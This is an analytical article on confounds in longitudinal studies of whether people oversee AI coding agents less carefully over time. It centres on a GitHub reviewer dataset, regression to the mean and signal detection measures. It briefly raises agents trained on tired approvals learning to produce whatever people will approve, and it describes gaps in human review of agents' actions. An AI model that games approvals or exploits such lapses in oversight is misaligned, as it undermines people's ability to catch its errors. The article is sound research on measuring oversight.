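# Confounds in longitudinal field studies of how people's oversight of AI changes

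## What the studies measure and what habituation means

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for its user, such as running commands, editing files or submitting code. Most agents work under human oversight, in which a person approves the actions, reviews the result, or steps in to correct or stop the work. Longitudinal field studies follow these people in their ordinary jobs over weeks or months and record whether they check the agent differently as they gain experience with it. For example, in *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers on the code-hosting site GitHub approved a growing share of agents' code over seven months.

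Such a trend may mean that the reviewers have stopped checking the agent's work, but the agent may also have improved, or the reviewers may have been handling easier tasks by the end. A confound here is anything that changes alongside experience and could produce the same trend without any loss of care.

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." In this account, users who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention ("approval fatigue"). Users who delegate the work also get less practice at it and lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents learn to produce whatever tired people will approve.

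Mitchell and her co-authors respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a reason to doubt that people will adapt, but finding out whether they do requires evidence collected over time, and much of the paper's evidence comes from older automation, self-reports and short studies. The paper also proposes warning signs for employers to track, including a falling rate of disagreement with the agent. Mitchell and her co-authors take this to suggest "growing acquiescence rather than improving agent quality", but the rate would also fall if the agent were improving.

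### From approval rates to detection rates

Field studies mostly rely on data the software already records. The approval rate is the share of an agent's actions or submissions that a person accepts. Researchers also count interruptions (the times a user stops the agent mid-task), review comments and requests for changes, and they time the reviews. These are measures of visible checking, and all of them can change while the person's care stays the same. The approval rate rises when the agent makes fewer errors, even if the reviewer is just as strict. Reviewers comment less when there is less to object to. In Yu and colleagues' data, review time runs from when a pull request (a proposed code change that must be reviewed before it joins the project) is opened to when the review arrives, so it includes hours in which nobody was reading.

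The detection rate is the share of the agent's real errors that the person catches. It is the only one of these measures that bears directly on whether oversight works, because oversight is meant to catch errors. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody has a full list of the errors in ordinary work. Researchers therefore usually plant errors of their own.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 programmers in a laboratory. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

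Participants' visible activity was also a poor guide to how carefully they were working. They spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they resolved the defect, against 43% on tasks where they missed it, so an analyst who counted keystrokes would have mistaken careful reading for idleness. Participants did spend longer on the tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though part of that gap presumably comes from repairing the defect after finding it.

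People who oversee AI carefully in one task may be less careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Code review can miss the harm from such actions, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code. Many of these developers would count as careful in a study of code review alone but might count as careless in a study of permission prompts alone.

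The detection rate has a weakness too, which is that someone who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a work on testing how well people use AI, therefore scores false alarms as well, meaning correct items that the person changes or rejects. It treats checking as a problem in signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, does the same for monitoring. With a detection rate $H$ and a false-alarm rate $F$, two numbers describe the checker:

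$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the person tells bad work from good, and the criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence the person wants before objecting.

Suppose a reviewer starts out catching 80% of errors and wrongly objecting to 20% of correct items, which gives a $d'$ of 1.68. Months later she catches only 40% of errors. If she now reads half the items and approves the rest unread, her false alarm rate also halves, to 10%, and $d'$ drops to 1.03. If she instead reads everything but objects only on strong evidence, $d'$ stays at 1.68 and her false alarm rate falls to about 3%. Both changes let the same number of errors through and raise her approval rate, but she has stopped reading some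 items only in the first case. Distinguishing the two cases requires many planted errors. With only a handful per person, observed rates of 0 or 100% are common, and $\Phi^{-1}$, which is used to compute $d'$, is infinite at both.

### Four reasons to check less

Psychologists define habituation more narrowly than "getting used to it". The review *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard definition from Rankin and colleagues' *Habituation revisited* (2009), "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation", which excludes decrements caused by tired senses or muscles. The response also recovers over time, and experimenters can test for this as one sign of habituation. In oversight, habituation means that a person pays less attention to the hundredth permission prompt than to the first because the prompts are repeated, not because the person is tired or has learned anything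 about the agent.

Calibration means adjusting how much one checks to the evidence about how reliable the agent is. From outside, it can look exactly like habituation. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error wastes an hour. If the agent errs once in 10 times, a check saves 4.8 minutes on average and is worth doing. If the agent errs once in 50 times, a check saves just under 1 minute and is not worth doing, so it is sensible for someone who discovers that the agent errs this rarely to stop checking.

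People do not always calibrate well. In the laboratory study, Dissanayake and colleagues also gave participants tasks in which the agent's code failed visibly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure is based on six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. If the gap is real, habituation does not explain it well, since one correct task is hardly any repetition. It looks more like participants gave far too much weight to the last thing they saw.

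Tiredness within a session is a third process. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible for people even in theory. Tiredness builds up over hours and should mostly lift by the next morning, so in principle it is easy to distinguish from a change over months. But experienced users may run longer sessions, and then checking averaged over whole sessions will fall with experience even if everyone starts each day equally alert.

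The fourth process is a deliberate change of method. A developer who confines the agent to a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits damage) and blocks dangerous commands may then read almost no approval prompts and still be safer than before. Other developers have a second agent check the first. The person then catches a smaller share of problems at the prompt, possibly none, while the whole setup catches more.

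Practitioners report all four processes when researchers ask about them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 reached the questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably. The survey also found that 42.1% sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload, and that 50.5% set limits on the agent in advance. These are recollections collected at a single point in time, and the categories overlap, so they can't be used to work out how much of a decline each process explains.

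Asking people directly doesn't settle which process is at work either. One interviewee recalled worrying about permissions at first and then thinking, "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". That could be habituation to a familiar prompt, or a reasonable inference that a request much like twenty harmless ones is probably harmless. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews described both, saying, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

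The loss of skill that worries Mitchell and colleagues is different again, because it can occur without any drop in visible checking. A reviewer who no longer understands the code can spend as long on it and write as many comments as before, and only their detection rate would fall.

### The causal quantity

A study of habituation is after a causal effect. Call each occasion on which a person is asked to check the agent an exposure. The effect is the change in the probability of catching a given error that more prior exposures cause, while the agent, the task and the workload stay the same. Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, works on a closely related problem, how repeated interviews change people's answers to surveys, and his notation carries over. Let $Y(s)$ be 1 if the person would catch the error after $s$ exposures and 0 if not. The effect of going from 10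 exposures to 200 is then

$$\Delta = \Pr[Y(200)=1] - \Pr[Y(10)=1]$$

for the same people, error, agent, task and workload. If people would catch the error 70% of the time after 10 exposures and 55% of the time after 200, $\Delta$ is minus 15 percentage points. At any one moment a person has only one history, so nobody ever observes both terms for the same person in the same situation. The design of the study has to supply the missing one.

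$\Delta$ includes more than habituation, because during the extra 190 exposures the person also learns how often this agent goes wrong and practises finding its mistakes. Isolating habituation would mean equalising that knowledge too, for example by telling everyone the agent's error rate at the start. $\Delta$ could also have either sign. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. They saw their first-round results before starting the second, so this was repetition with feedback, which many people who approve prompts at work never get.

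### Comparing people with themselves

Most of the better field studies use within-person comparisons, which compare someone's later behaviour with their own earlier behaviour. This removes the effect of stable traits. Suppose a cautious reviewer always approves 20% of submissions and a lenient one always approves 60%. If the cautious reviewer does most of the reviewing in January and the lenient one does most of it in June, the overall approval rate rises steeply. A within-person comparison correctly shows no change, because each reviewer's rate is the same in both months.

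Eye-tracking data from the laboratory study show that pooling participants can reverse a result. When Dissanayake and colleagues pooled everyone, tasks with a resolved defect had fewer eye fixations per minute than tasks with a missed one (147 against 167). But the 16 participants who resolved one silent defect and missed another made about 7 more fixations per minute on the task where they resolved the defect. The pooled comparison also reflected differences between people who tended to resolve defects and people who tended to miss them.

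The subtraction leaves in place everything that changes over time. Between January and June the agent may have gone through several versions. The reviewer may have moved to a different project, taken on twice as many reviews, or become a better programmer. *Within-Person Variability Score-Based Causal Inference* (2020) makes a related distinction between stable traits and factors that accumulate, and treats the latter as possible unobserved confounders. A growing backlog could be such a confounder.

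The problem is harder when exposure and behaviour affect each other. A user who has a good first month with an agent may delegate more to it, which raises the number of exposures, and may also check less. The heavy users then check least, but the good first month caused both the heavy use and the reduced checking. Adjusting for the user's earlier approvals to correct for this can introduce a new bias, because still earlier exposures helped to produce those approvals. *Individual causal effects from observational longitudinal studies with time-varying exposures* (2021) describes this as treatment-confounder feedback and notes that standard methods cannot account for it.

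### Tenure, date and start date

One limit remains even if a researcher records everything perfectly. Tenure is how long a person has used the agent, and it obeys an identity:

tenure = date − start date

Any two of a user's start date, tenure and the current date determine the third. People who started in the same period form a cohort. A researcher would like to separate three effects: tenure (which includes any habituation), calendar date (a better agent, a busier season) and cohort (early adopters may differ from latecomers). The table shows why the data cannot separate them, using the approval rates, in percent, of three invented users.

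| User | January | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, started in January | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 |
| Ben, started in March | – | 40 | 44 | 48 |
| Chloe, started in May | – | – | 40 | 44 |

Several combinations of effects would produce this same table. The most natural reading is that each month of tenure adds 2 points to the approval rate and nothing else matters. Tenure could also have no effect, if improvements in the agent add 2 points per calendar month and people who start later are stricter by 2 points for each month of delay. Or each month of tenure could make people *stricter* by 1 point, while the calendar date adds 3 points a month and each month of delay in starting subtracts 3. In this third case, approval rates rise even though experience increases scrutiny.

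Adding any number to the monthly tenure slope, subtracting it from the date slope and adding it to the start-date slope leaves every cell the same. Statisticians call this the age-period-cohort problem, and *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) works through the algebra. Data from three million users would not separate the three slopes. A common regression for such data, which gives each person and each date its own level, would not separate them either, because together those levels absorb the whole linear tenure trend.

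Okubo proves that when new cohorts enter in every period and their records overlap enough, the data can identify the curvature of the tenure effect but not its level or linear trend. For example, if every cohort's approval rate jumps in its second month and then levels off, regardless of the calendar date, no combination of linear trends can reproduce that pattern. But many people fear a slow, steady decline in oversight, which has no curvature to detect.

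Counting exposures instead of months is another partial solution. In the US Current Population Survey, households answer questions for four months, rest for eight and return for four more, and Okubo shows that this uneven spacing can distinguish a change that builds up with each interview from one that builds up with each month. People also use agents unevenly, and Yu and colleagues use this variation by including both the calendar date and a review's position in the reviewer's own sequence in one regression. But nobody sets the pace of reviewing in advance, as the survey does for its interviews, so a month with many agent reviews may also be a month with a heavy workload, or the month after a new version of the agent came out.

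## GitHub reviewers who approved more agent code over seven months

Yu and colleagues made a within-person comparison of how GitHub reviewers judged agents' code. The reviews come from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan built it by searching for traces that agents leave, such as the name of Devin's bot account or a branch name beginning with "codex/" (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). The current version runs to 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). It has detailed review records for 33,596 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in projects with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity.

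A review record gives the reviewer, the time and the verdict, which can be an approval, a request for changes or just a comment. The record doesn't show how much of the code the reviewer read or whether the code contained errors. The dataset names the agent but not its version.

AIDev contains 16,895 reviews by 2,494 people. Yu and colleagues kept the 400 people who had reviewed agents' work at least 10 times, which left 11,429 reviews. Of these 400, the median reviewer contributed 17 reviews, and 52 people contributed 50 or more. The dataset spans seven months, but many individual records are much shorter. In a filtered sample of AIDev, *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found no pull requests from Codex or Copilot before the middle of May 2025, so anyone who reviewed only those two agents had at most about 11 weeks of experience with them.

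Yu and colleagues sorted each person's reviews by date and split them at the midpoint. Approvals made up 30.1% of reviews in the early halves and 36.8% in the late halves. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. If approval were not changing on average, a shift this consistent would turn up less than once in a million times. The authors also divided the records into ten equal parts, or deciles, running from a person's first reviews to their last:

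| Decile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals (%) | 27.9 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 28.1 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Change requests (%) | 11.2 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

Yu and colleagues also report change-request rates of 11.2% for the early half and 5.6% for the late half, but those are the rates for the first and tenth deciles. Averaging the five deciles in each half gives about 8.9% and 6.7%, a smaller fall.

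Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 per review in the first decile to 0.79 in the tenth. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the early halves to 13.5 hours in the late halves.

An approval rate of 30% can understate how much of the agents' work reviewers accepted, because the rate counts every review, including those that only comment. In the first decile, about 61% of reviews were neither approvals nor change requests, and most of these were presumably plain comments. Someone who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it has an approval rate of 33%, although they accepted the only submission they saw. Projects eventually merged 69% of the 7,156 closed pull requests in Pinna and colleagues' sample.

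The shift also looks smaller as a count. If the two halves are equal in size, the rise from 30.1% to 36.8% amounts to about 383 extra approvals among 400 people, or roughly one per person.

### The case for habituation

Yu and colleagues rely less on the approval rate alone than on the whole pattern, in which reviewers who approved more also commented less. Inline comments fell by 0.48 per review among reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points, but rose by 0.10 among those whose rate barely moved. The changes in approval and commenting come from the same short records, so noise may account for some of the link between them. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely.

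Their other checks seem to rule out other explanations. The number of reviews a person had already done predicted approval better than the date did. Reviewers who dealt with several agents came to approve more code from most of them, so an improvement in one product would not explain the rise. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become lenient about code in general. Pull requests did not get smaller. The researchers suggest that delays grew because pull requests waited longer in a queue, and that reviewers then looked at them more briefly. Better agents alone would not obviously make reviewers slower or make them approve less of their colleagues' work.

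The drop in comments is weak evidence that reviewers inspected the code less closely. Nobody measured how long they spent reading, and they could also have commented less because the code improved or because they had sensibly adjusted how much they trusted the agents.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, examined 10,104 inline comments from the same 400 people. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments did not become less varied in vocabulary, less technical or less likely to ask for something specific. Their average length was 17.6 words in the first decile and 17.5 in the tenth. This pattern would arise if reviewers approved some pull requests without reading them and read the rest as before, or if more pull requests had nothing wrong with them.

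The follow-up did find that the content of comments changed. It used a language model to place each comment in a space where similar comments lie close together. The average distance between a reviewer's early and late comments was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when the comments were shuffled into random order. But comments from the same week are often about the same project, or even the same pull request, and shuffling breaks up those clusters. A reviewer who moved to different work would therefore show the same drift.

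Commenting may also have declined for reasons unrelated to agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand changed lines in open-source AI projects had fallen by about 50% overall since early 2024. They fell for every type of pull request, including those with no sign of AI. That measure also falls if pull requests get longer, and the projects differ from those in AIDev. Still, Yu and colleagues used human-written pull requests as a comparison for approvals but not for comments, so they cannot show that the decline in comments was specific to agents.

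Their largest caveat is that they "lack a direct measure of agent code quality over time". They note that the agents received updates during 2025, and that if the code improved, approving more of it was rational. Pinna and colleagues found that the share of Devin's pull requests that projects merged rose from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks. Devin's work also shifted towards new features, which projects merge less often than documentation (66% against 82%), so easier tasks are not an obvious explanation for the rise. Devin may have improved, or maintainers may have become less strict. Merge rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because the maintainers whose strictness is in question also decide what to merge.

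### Experience against date

Yu and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression (a model of a yes-or-no outcome) on sequence and date for each of 343 reviewers. The remaining 57 had approved either everything or nothing, which left no variation to model. The coefficient for place in the sequence averaged +0.11 and was positive for 65% of reviewers, while the coefficient for date averaged −0.007 and was positive for 46%. Yu and colleagues conclude that experience drove the trend.

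Within one person, though, a review's place in the sequence and its date rise together, and only an uneven pace of reviewing separates them. If the correlation between place and date is 0.95, the standard error on each coefficient is about three times as large as it would be with only one of them in the model. With 17 reviews, of which about five are approvals, the estimate was already very uncertain. By a rough calculation, the error for a single reviewer would be ten times the size of the effect implied by a rise from 30.1% to 36.8%. Averaging over 343 reviewers would reduce the error to about half the size of the effect, which is still too large to separate experience from date with confidence.

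The count of positive coefficients is stronger evidence. Of the 343 reviewers, 65% had positive coefficients, which would be very unlikely if the order of a person's reviews were unrelated to approval. Something tied to that order, and not just to the date, therefore probably predicts approval. It could be experience, or it could be the order of reviews within a single pull request, discussed below.

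### Human-written pull requests as a comparison

For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, approvals made up 30.7% of reviews of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of reviews of human ones. By June, the human figure had fallen to 29.1%, and the agents' figure was about 10 points higher. The agents' figure had therefore gone from 7 points below the human one to about 10 points above it, and the fall in approval of human work accounted for about half of that 17-point shift. Habituation to agents would not explain this fall, so something else was probably changing too.

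The comparison works only if approval rates for agent and human pull requests would have moved in parallel had the reviewers stayed the same. This assumption could fail if developers increasingly gave their easy work to agents and kept the hard work. Suppose that throughout the seven months, reviewers approve in 50% of their reviews of easy pull requests and 20% of their reviews of hard ones. If the easy share of agents' work grows from a third to 70%, approval of agents' code rises from 30% to 41%. If the easy share of human work shrinks from 60% to 30%, approval of human code falls from 38% to 29%. These invented numbers come close to the published trends without any change in the reviewers.

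Pinna and colleagues' data count against the simplest version of this explanation, because Devin and Copilot both moved towards new features, a relatively hard category. But the task labels do not rule it out, because adding a feature can be easier than fixing a bug.

The set of agents changed as well. Nearly all the agents' pull requests in January must have come from Devin, since the records for the others start later, while the July figure mixes several agents. This could push the trend either way, because the share of reviews that were approvals differed between agents. In the early halves of Yu and colleagues' data, it was 28% for Copilot, 33% for Devin and 36% for Codex.

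The sample of human-written pull requests appears to be the one that Li and colleagues published with the original version of AIDev, because both contain exactly 6,618 pull requests. Li and colleagues stopped collecting data for that version on 22 June 2025. If the samples are the same, every human-written pull request reviewed in July had already been open for more than a week. Projects usually merge good human work much faster (the median was 3.9 hours), so the July reviews would mostly be of pull requests that had not been merged quickly. This would explain why Yu and colleagues found only 207 reviews of human-written pull requests in July, and why just 22.2% of them were approvals. Yu and colleagues warn that the July figure is noisy, but it may also be biased.

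Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, cleaned AIDev's human sample by hand. They removed 1,044 pull requests that bots or AI agents had written, which left 5,574 of 6,618. Yu and colleagues do not mention a similar clean-up, so about one in six of their "human" pull requests may not have been human. Such mislabelling would more likely hide a difference between agents and people than create one, but it makes the size of the difference hard to trust.

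### Size and differences between agents

Yu and colleagues infer that later pull requests were not easier because the median number of changed lines per pull request stayed flat, but size is a weak proxy for difficulty. A three-line change to a login system can need more care than 300 lines of documentation. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, the merge rate ranged from 84% for routine chores to 55% for performance work, so a shift in the mix of tasks can change approval a lot while the median size stays the same. The number of changed lines also doesn't measure how many of them are wrong.

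The results for individual agents are harder to interpret than the overall trend:

| Agent | Reviewers | Change in approval rate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

In the table, only Copilot's reviewers show a clear change, which on its own suggests a cause specific to Copilot. Yu and colleagues think Copilot's larger shift fits its position as the most mature agent in the period, but Copilot is the last of the five agents to appear in Pinna and colleagues' sample.

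The cross-agent check points the other way. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by 9.8 points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin, which suggests a general change in the reviewers. It fell by 10.3 points for Cursor, but that figure is based on only 10 cases. The check uses 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and the authors acknowledge that almost none of them let two agents be compared directly within the same person. The similar averages therefore come largely from different people.

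Neither result is strong enough to outweigh the other. All four intervals in the table are consistent with a rise of about 7 points across agents, but also with a rise only for Copilot. Even a rise across all agents would not show that habituation was the cause, because several agents could have improved over the same months.

### A trend in the opposite direction

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied other GitHub projects and found what they describe as the opposite result. The share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written work. Both findings can be true because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anybody reviewed the code, while Yu and colleagues measured what regular reviewers decided. Most of the fall also happened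 after Yu and colleagues' records end.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that some of their results reverse depending on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if these developers count as independent reviewers, but less if they count as authors.

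Yu and colleagues do not separate these developers from other reviewers. A developer who learns to give an agent better instructions will find less to correct and can approve the code sooner without being less careful. Some comments are also instructions rather than evaluations. Duma and colleagues classified 28% of the human comments in discussions of agents' pull requests as instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check. (Inline comments, which Yu and colleagues counted, are in a separate table, and the share there may differ.) If agents need fewer instructions over time, the number of comments will fall even if nobody checks less.

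### Approvals come at the end of a thread

The argument for a further threat rests on how GitHub stores reviews. Neither of Yu and colleagues' papers discusses this threat, and no published analysis has tested the argument on these data.

One person can review the same pull request several times. GitHub's API, which researchers use to download reviews, returns all of a pull request's reviews in chronological order (*REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*). In a typical thread, the reviewer comments, the agent revises the code, and the reviewer looks again and approves. Approval usually ends the thread because the project can then merge the code, so comments tend to come early and approvals late.

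Suppose a reviewer handles five pull requests one after another. Each time she comments once and then approves. Her ten reviews are:

comment, approve, comment, approve, comment | approve, comment, approve, comment, approve

The bar marks the midpoint. Her approval rate is 40% in the early half and 60% in the late half, although she treated all five pull requests identically. With six pull requests, the two rates would be equal. As long as every thread runs to its end, the late half has at least as many approvals as the early half, so the error does not cancel out across reviewers. The error can be in the opposite direction when the dataset stops before a thread reaches its approval. It grows when a reviewer has several threads open at the midpoint, because their comments fall in the early half and their approvals in the late half.

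In this example the late half has one extra approval, and the entire published shift is about one extra approval per reviewer. An extra approval has the largest effect on short records. In the late half, it makes a difference of about 12 points for someone with 17 reviews and 2 points for someone with 100. The paper describes the 400 people both as having reviewed at least 10 different pull requests and as having left at least 10 reviews. The difference matters because ten reviews could come from as few as two or three long threads.

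The same mechanism could produce some of the other findings. When a reviewer comments on a pull request and approves it an hour later, her review count goes up by one but the date hardly changes. A regression on both will therefore attribute the change from comment to approval to the count. If her approval rate has no real trend over the months, the date will get a small negative coefficient that offsets the count's effect. Yu and colleagues found both a positive coefficient for the count and a slightly negative one for the date.

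The difference between Copilot and Codex is also consistent with this distortion, which has more room to occur in longer review threads. Pinna and colleagues counted 4.94 reviews per pull request for Copilot and 1.39 for Codex, although bots may have written some of these. The approval rate rose by 9.1 points for Copilot and only 1.8 for Codex. Pinna and colleagues also found that the share of Copilot's pull requests that projects merged stayed roughly flat. We would expect that share to rise if reviewers had become much more willing to accept Copilot's work.

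Other evidence suggests that threads cannot explain all of these changes. When a reviewer handles one pull request at a time, the distortion is concentrated at the start and end of the record, but approvals still rise from 30.0% to 34.2% without the first two and last two deciles. The follow-up has an almost identical decile table, which covers only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews. They averaged 49 reviews each, and their approval rate was about 7 points higher in the last five deciles than in the first five. That amounts to about 1.8 extra approvals per person, so threads alone could produce the rise only if these reviewers typically had around two unfinished threads at the midpoint. This is possible for a busy maintainer, but it requires a stronger assumption. Threads are even less likely to explain the delays. Later reviews in a thread do come longer after the pull request opened,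 but one displaced review per person is unlikely to have more than tripled the median delay.

The thread problem probably accounts for some of the rise in approvals. The published figures do not show how much.

### A reanalysis that would test it

The simplest test is to keep only each person's first review of each pull request and measure how often that review is an approval. The same pull request then can't contribute a person's comment to the early half and their approval to the late half. If the rise in approvals mostly disappears, the order of reviews within threads largely caused it.

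The same data would also allow a better separation of experience and date. On any given day, one person may be reviewing their fifth agent pull request and another their sixtieth, and a new version of Copilot reaches both of them at once. Separate regressions for each person cannot use this comparison. A single regression for everyone can:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{approve}_{ij}) = \alpha_i + \gamma_{w} + \delta_{v} + \beta\, n_{ij}$$

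Here $i$ is the reviewer and $j$ the pull request. The term $\alpha_i$ is the reviewer's general tendency to approve, $\gamma_w$ is the effect of anything that influences all reviewers in calendar week $w$, and $\delta_v$ is the effect of the agent and its version. The count $n_{ij}$ is the number of different agent pull requests the person had reviewed before this one, so reviewing the same one again does not increase it. The coefficient $\beta$ is the change in approval associated with one more agent pull request reviewed. AIDev labels task types, which researchers could add to the regression, but they would have to infer agent versions from release dates.

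A positive $\beta$ would be better evidence of a change in the reviewers than anything in the published analysis, but it would still combine reduced attention with whatever reviewers had rightly learned about the agents. To help separate the two, researchers could follow the approved code after the merge. Li and colleagues list among AIDev's open questions which agent pull requests last and which projects later revert or urgently repair. If approvals at first sight rose with experience, and projects later reverted a growing share of the code that experienced reviewers had approved, better agents would be a much less plausible explanation. The detection rate would still be incomplete, because reverts include only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

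## Regression to the mean in short review histories

Half of Yu and colleagues' 400 reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which leaves at most eight or nine in each half of a record. With so few reviews, an approval rate depends heavily on which pull requests a reviewer happened to get. Someone who got several bad ones early will look strict, and will probably look more lenient later, because such a run is unlikely to repeat. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an extreme measurement to score closer to average next time. Barnett and colleagues (2005) warn in *Regression to the mean* that it "can make natural variation in repeated data look like real change". The effect is more noticeable when measurements are noisier, and when researchers follow up only people chosen for their baseline value.

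The size of the effect follows from splitting a measured approval rate into a lasting tendency, $T$, and a chance part, $e$, which is different each time. A reviewer who measures far below average usually has a lower tendency than most people and also had an unlucky batch of pull requests. Her tendency carries over to the next measurement but her luck does not. The reliability, $r$, is the share of the measured variation between people that comes from lasting differences:

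$$X_1 = T + e_1, \qquad X_2 = T + e_2, \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

If the chance parts are unrelated to each other and to $T$, the two measurements have only $T$ in common, so their covariance is $\operatorname{Var}(T)$. The best straight-line prediction of $X_2$ from $X_1$ has a slope equal to that covariance divided by the variance of $X_1$, which is $r$. Someone who measures at a distance $d$ from the average $\mu$ is therefore expected at a distance $rd$ next time:

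$$E[X_2 \mid X_1 = \mu + d] = \mu + rd$$

Suppose the average approval rate is 30% and $r$ is 0.7. If a reviewer approved 10% of the time in her early half, 20 points below average, we should expect her to approve 16% of the time in her late half, 14 points below average. She will seem to have become 6 points more lenient although nothing about her has changed. If $r$ were zero, we would expect her late rate to be 30%. *Regressive research*, a work on experiments about unconscious mental processes, illustrates that extreme case with an awareness test no better than a coin toss. The people the test labels "unaware" are on average the same as everybody else.

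The value of 0.7 is a rough estimate for the GitHub reviewers. Yu and colleagues found that 52 of the 400 never approved anything and 5 approved everything. If every reviewer had the same 30% chance of approving, only about 11 would never approve anything, even if all the records were just 10 reviews long. So reviewers differ in how likely they are to approve. If their tendencies follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for proportions) wide enough to produce 52 reviewers who never approve anything in 17 reviews each, $r$ is a little over 0.7 for half a record.

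### How much of a reviewer's shift could be noise

Suppose that a reviewer approves each time with probability $p$, independently of the other reviews. The variance of the approval rate over $n$ reviews is then $p(1-p)/n$. The shift from the early half to the late half is a difference between two such rates, so their variances add. With $p$ at one third and 17 reviews split into 8 and 9, the standard deviation of the shift is

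$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{9}\right)} = \sqrt{0.222 \times 0.236} \approx 0.23$$

Yu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.25 for the actual shifts, which is a variance of about 0.063. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.053, so it could account for roughly 84% of the variation in how much reviewers changed.

That figure is probably too high, because the calculation gives everybody the same approval rate. Chance matters less for people whose rates are close to 0 or 100%, and someone who never approves anything contributes no noise. With the spread of tendencies estimated above, the standard deviation due to chance drops to about 0.19, which would account for 60% of the variation. Using the median record length for everyone matters less, since the extra noise in shorter records roughly offsets the lower noise in longer ones. The assumption of independence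 could be wrong in either direction, because a thread that alternates between comments and approvals varies less than coin flips do, and a run of similar pull requests makes the rate vary more.

So most of the individual "drift" could be noise. The rest would correspond to real changes with a standard deviation of between 10 and 16 points, but 17 reviews per person are too few to tell who changed. Even a reviewer who goes from 2 approvals in 8 reviews (25%) to 5 in 9 (56%) is within two standard deviations of no change. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, a review of nutrition research, advises against treating a change as a meaningful individual response unless it exceeds the expected variability. By contrast, Yu and colleagues count a shift of 5 points or more as "meaningful change", though one extra approval in a 17-review record shifts the approval rate by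 more than that.

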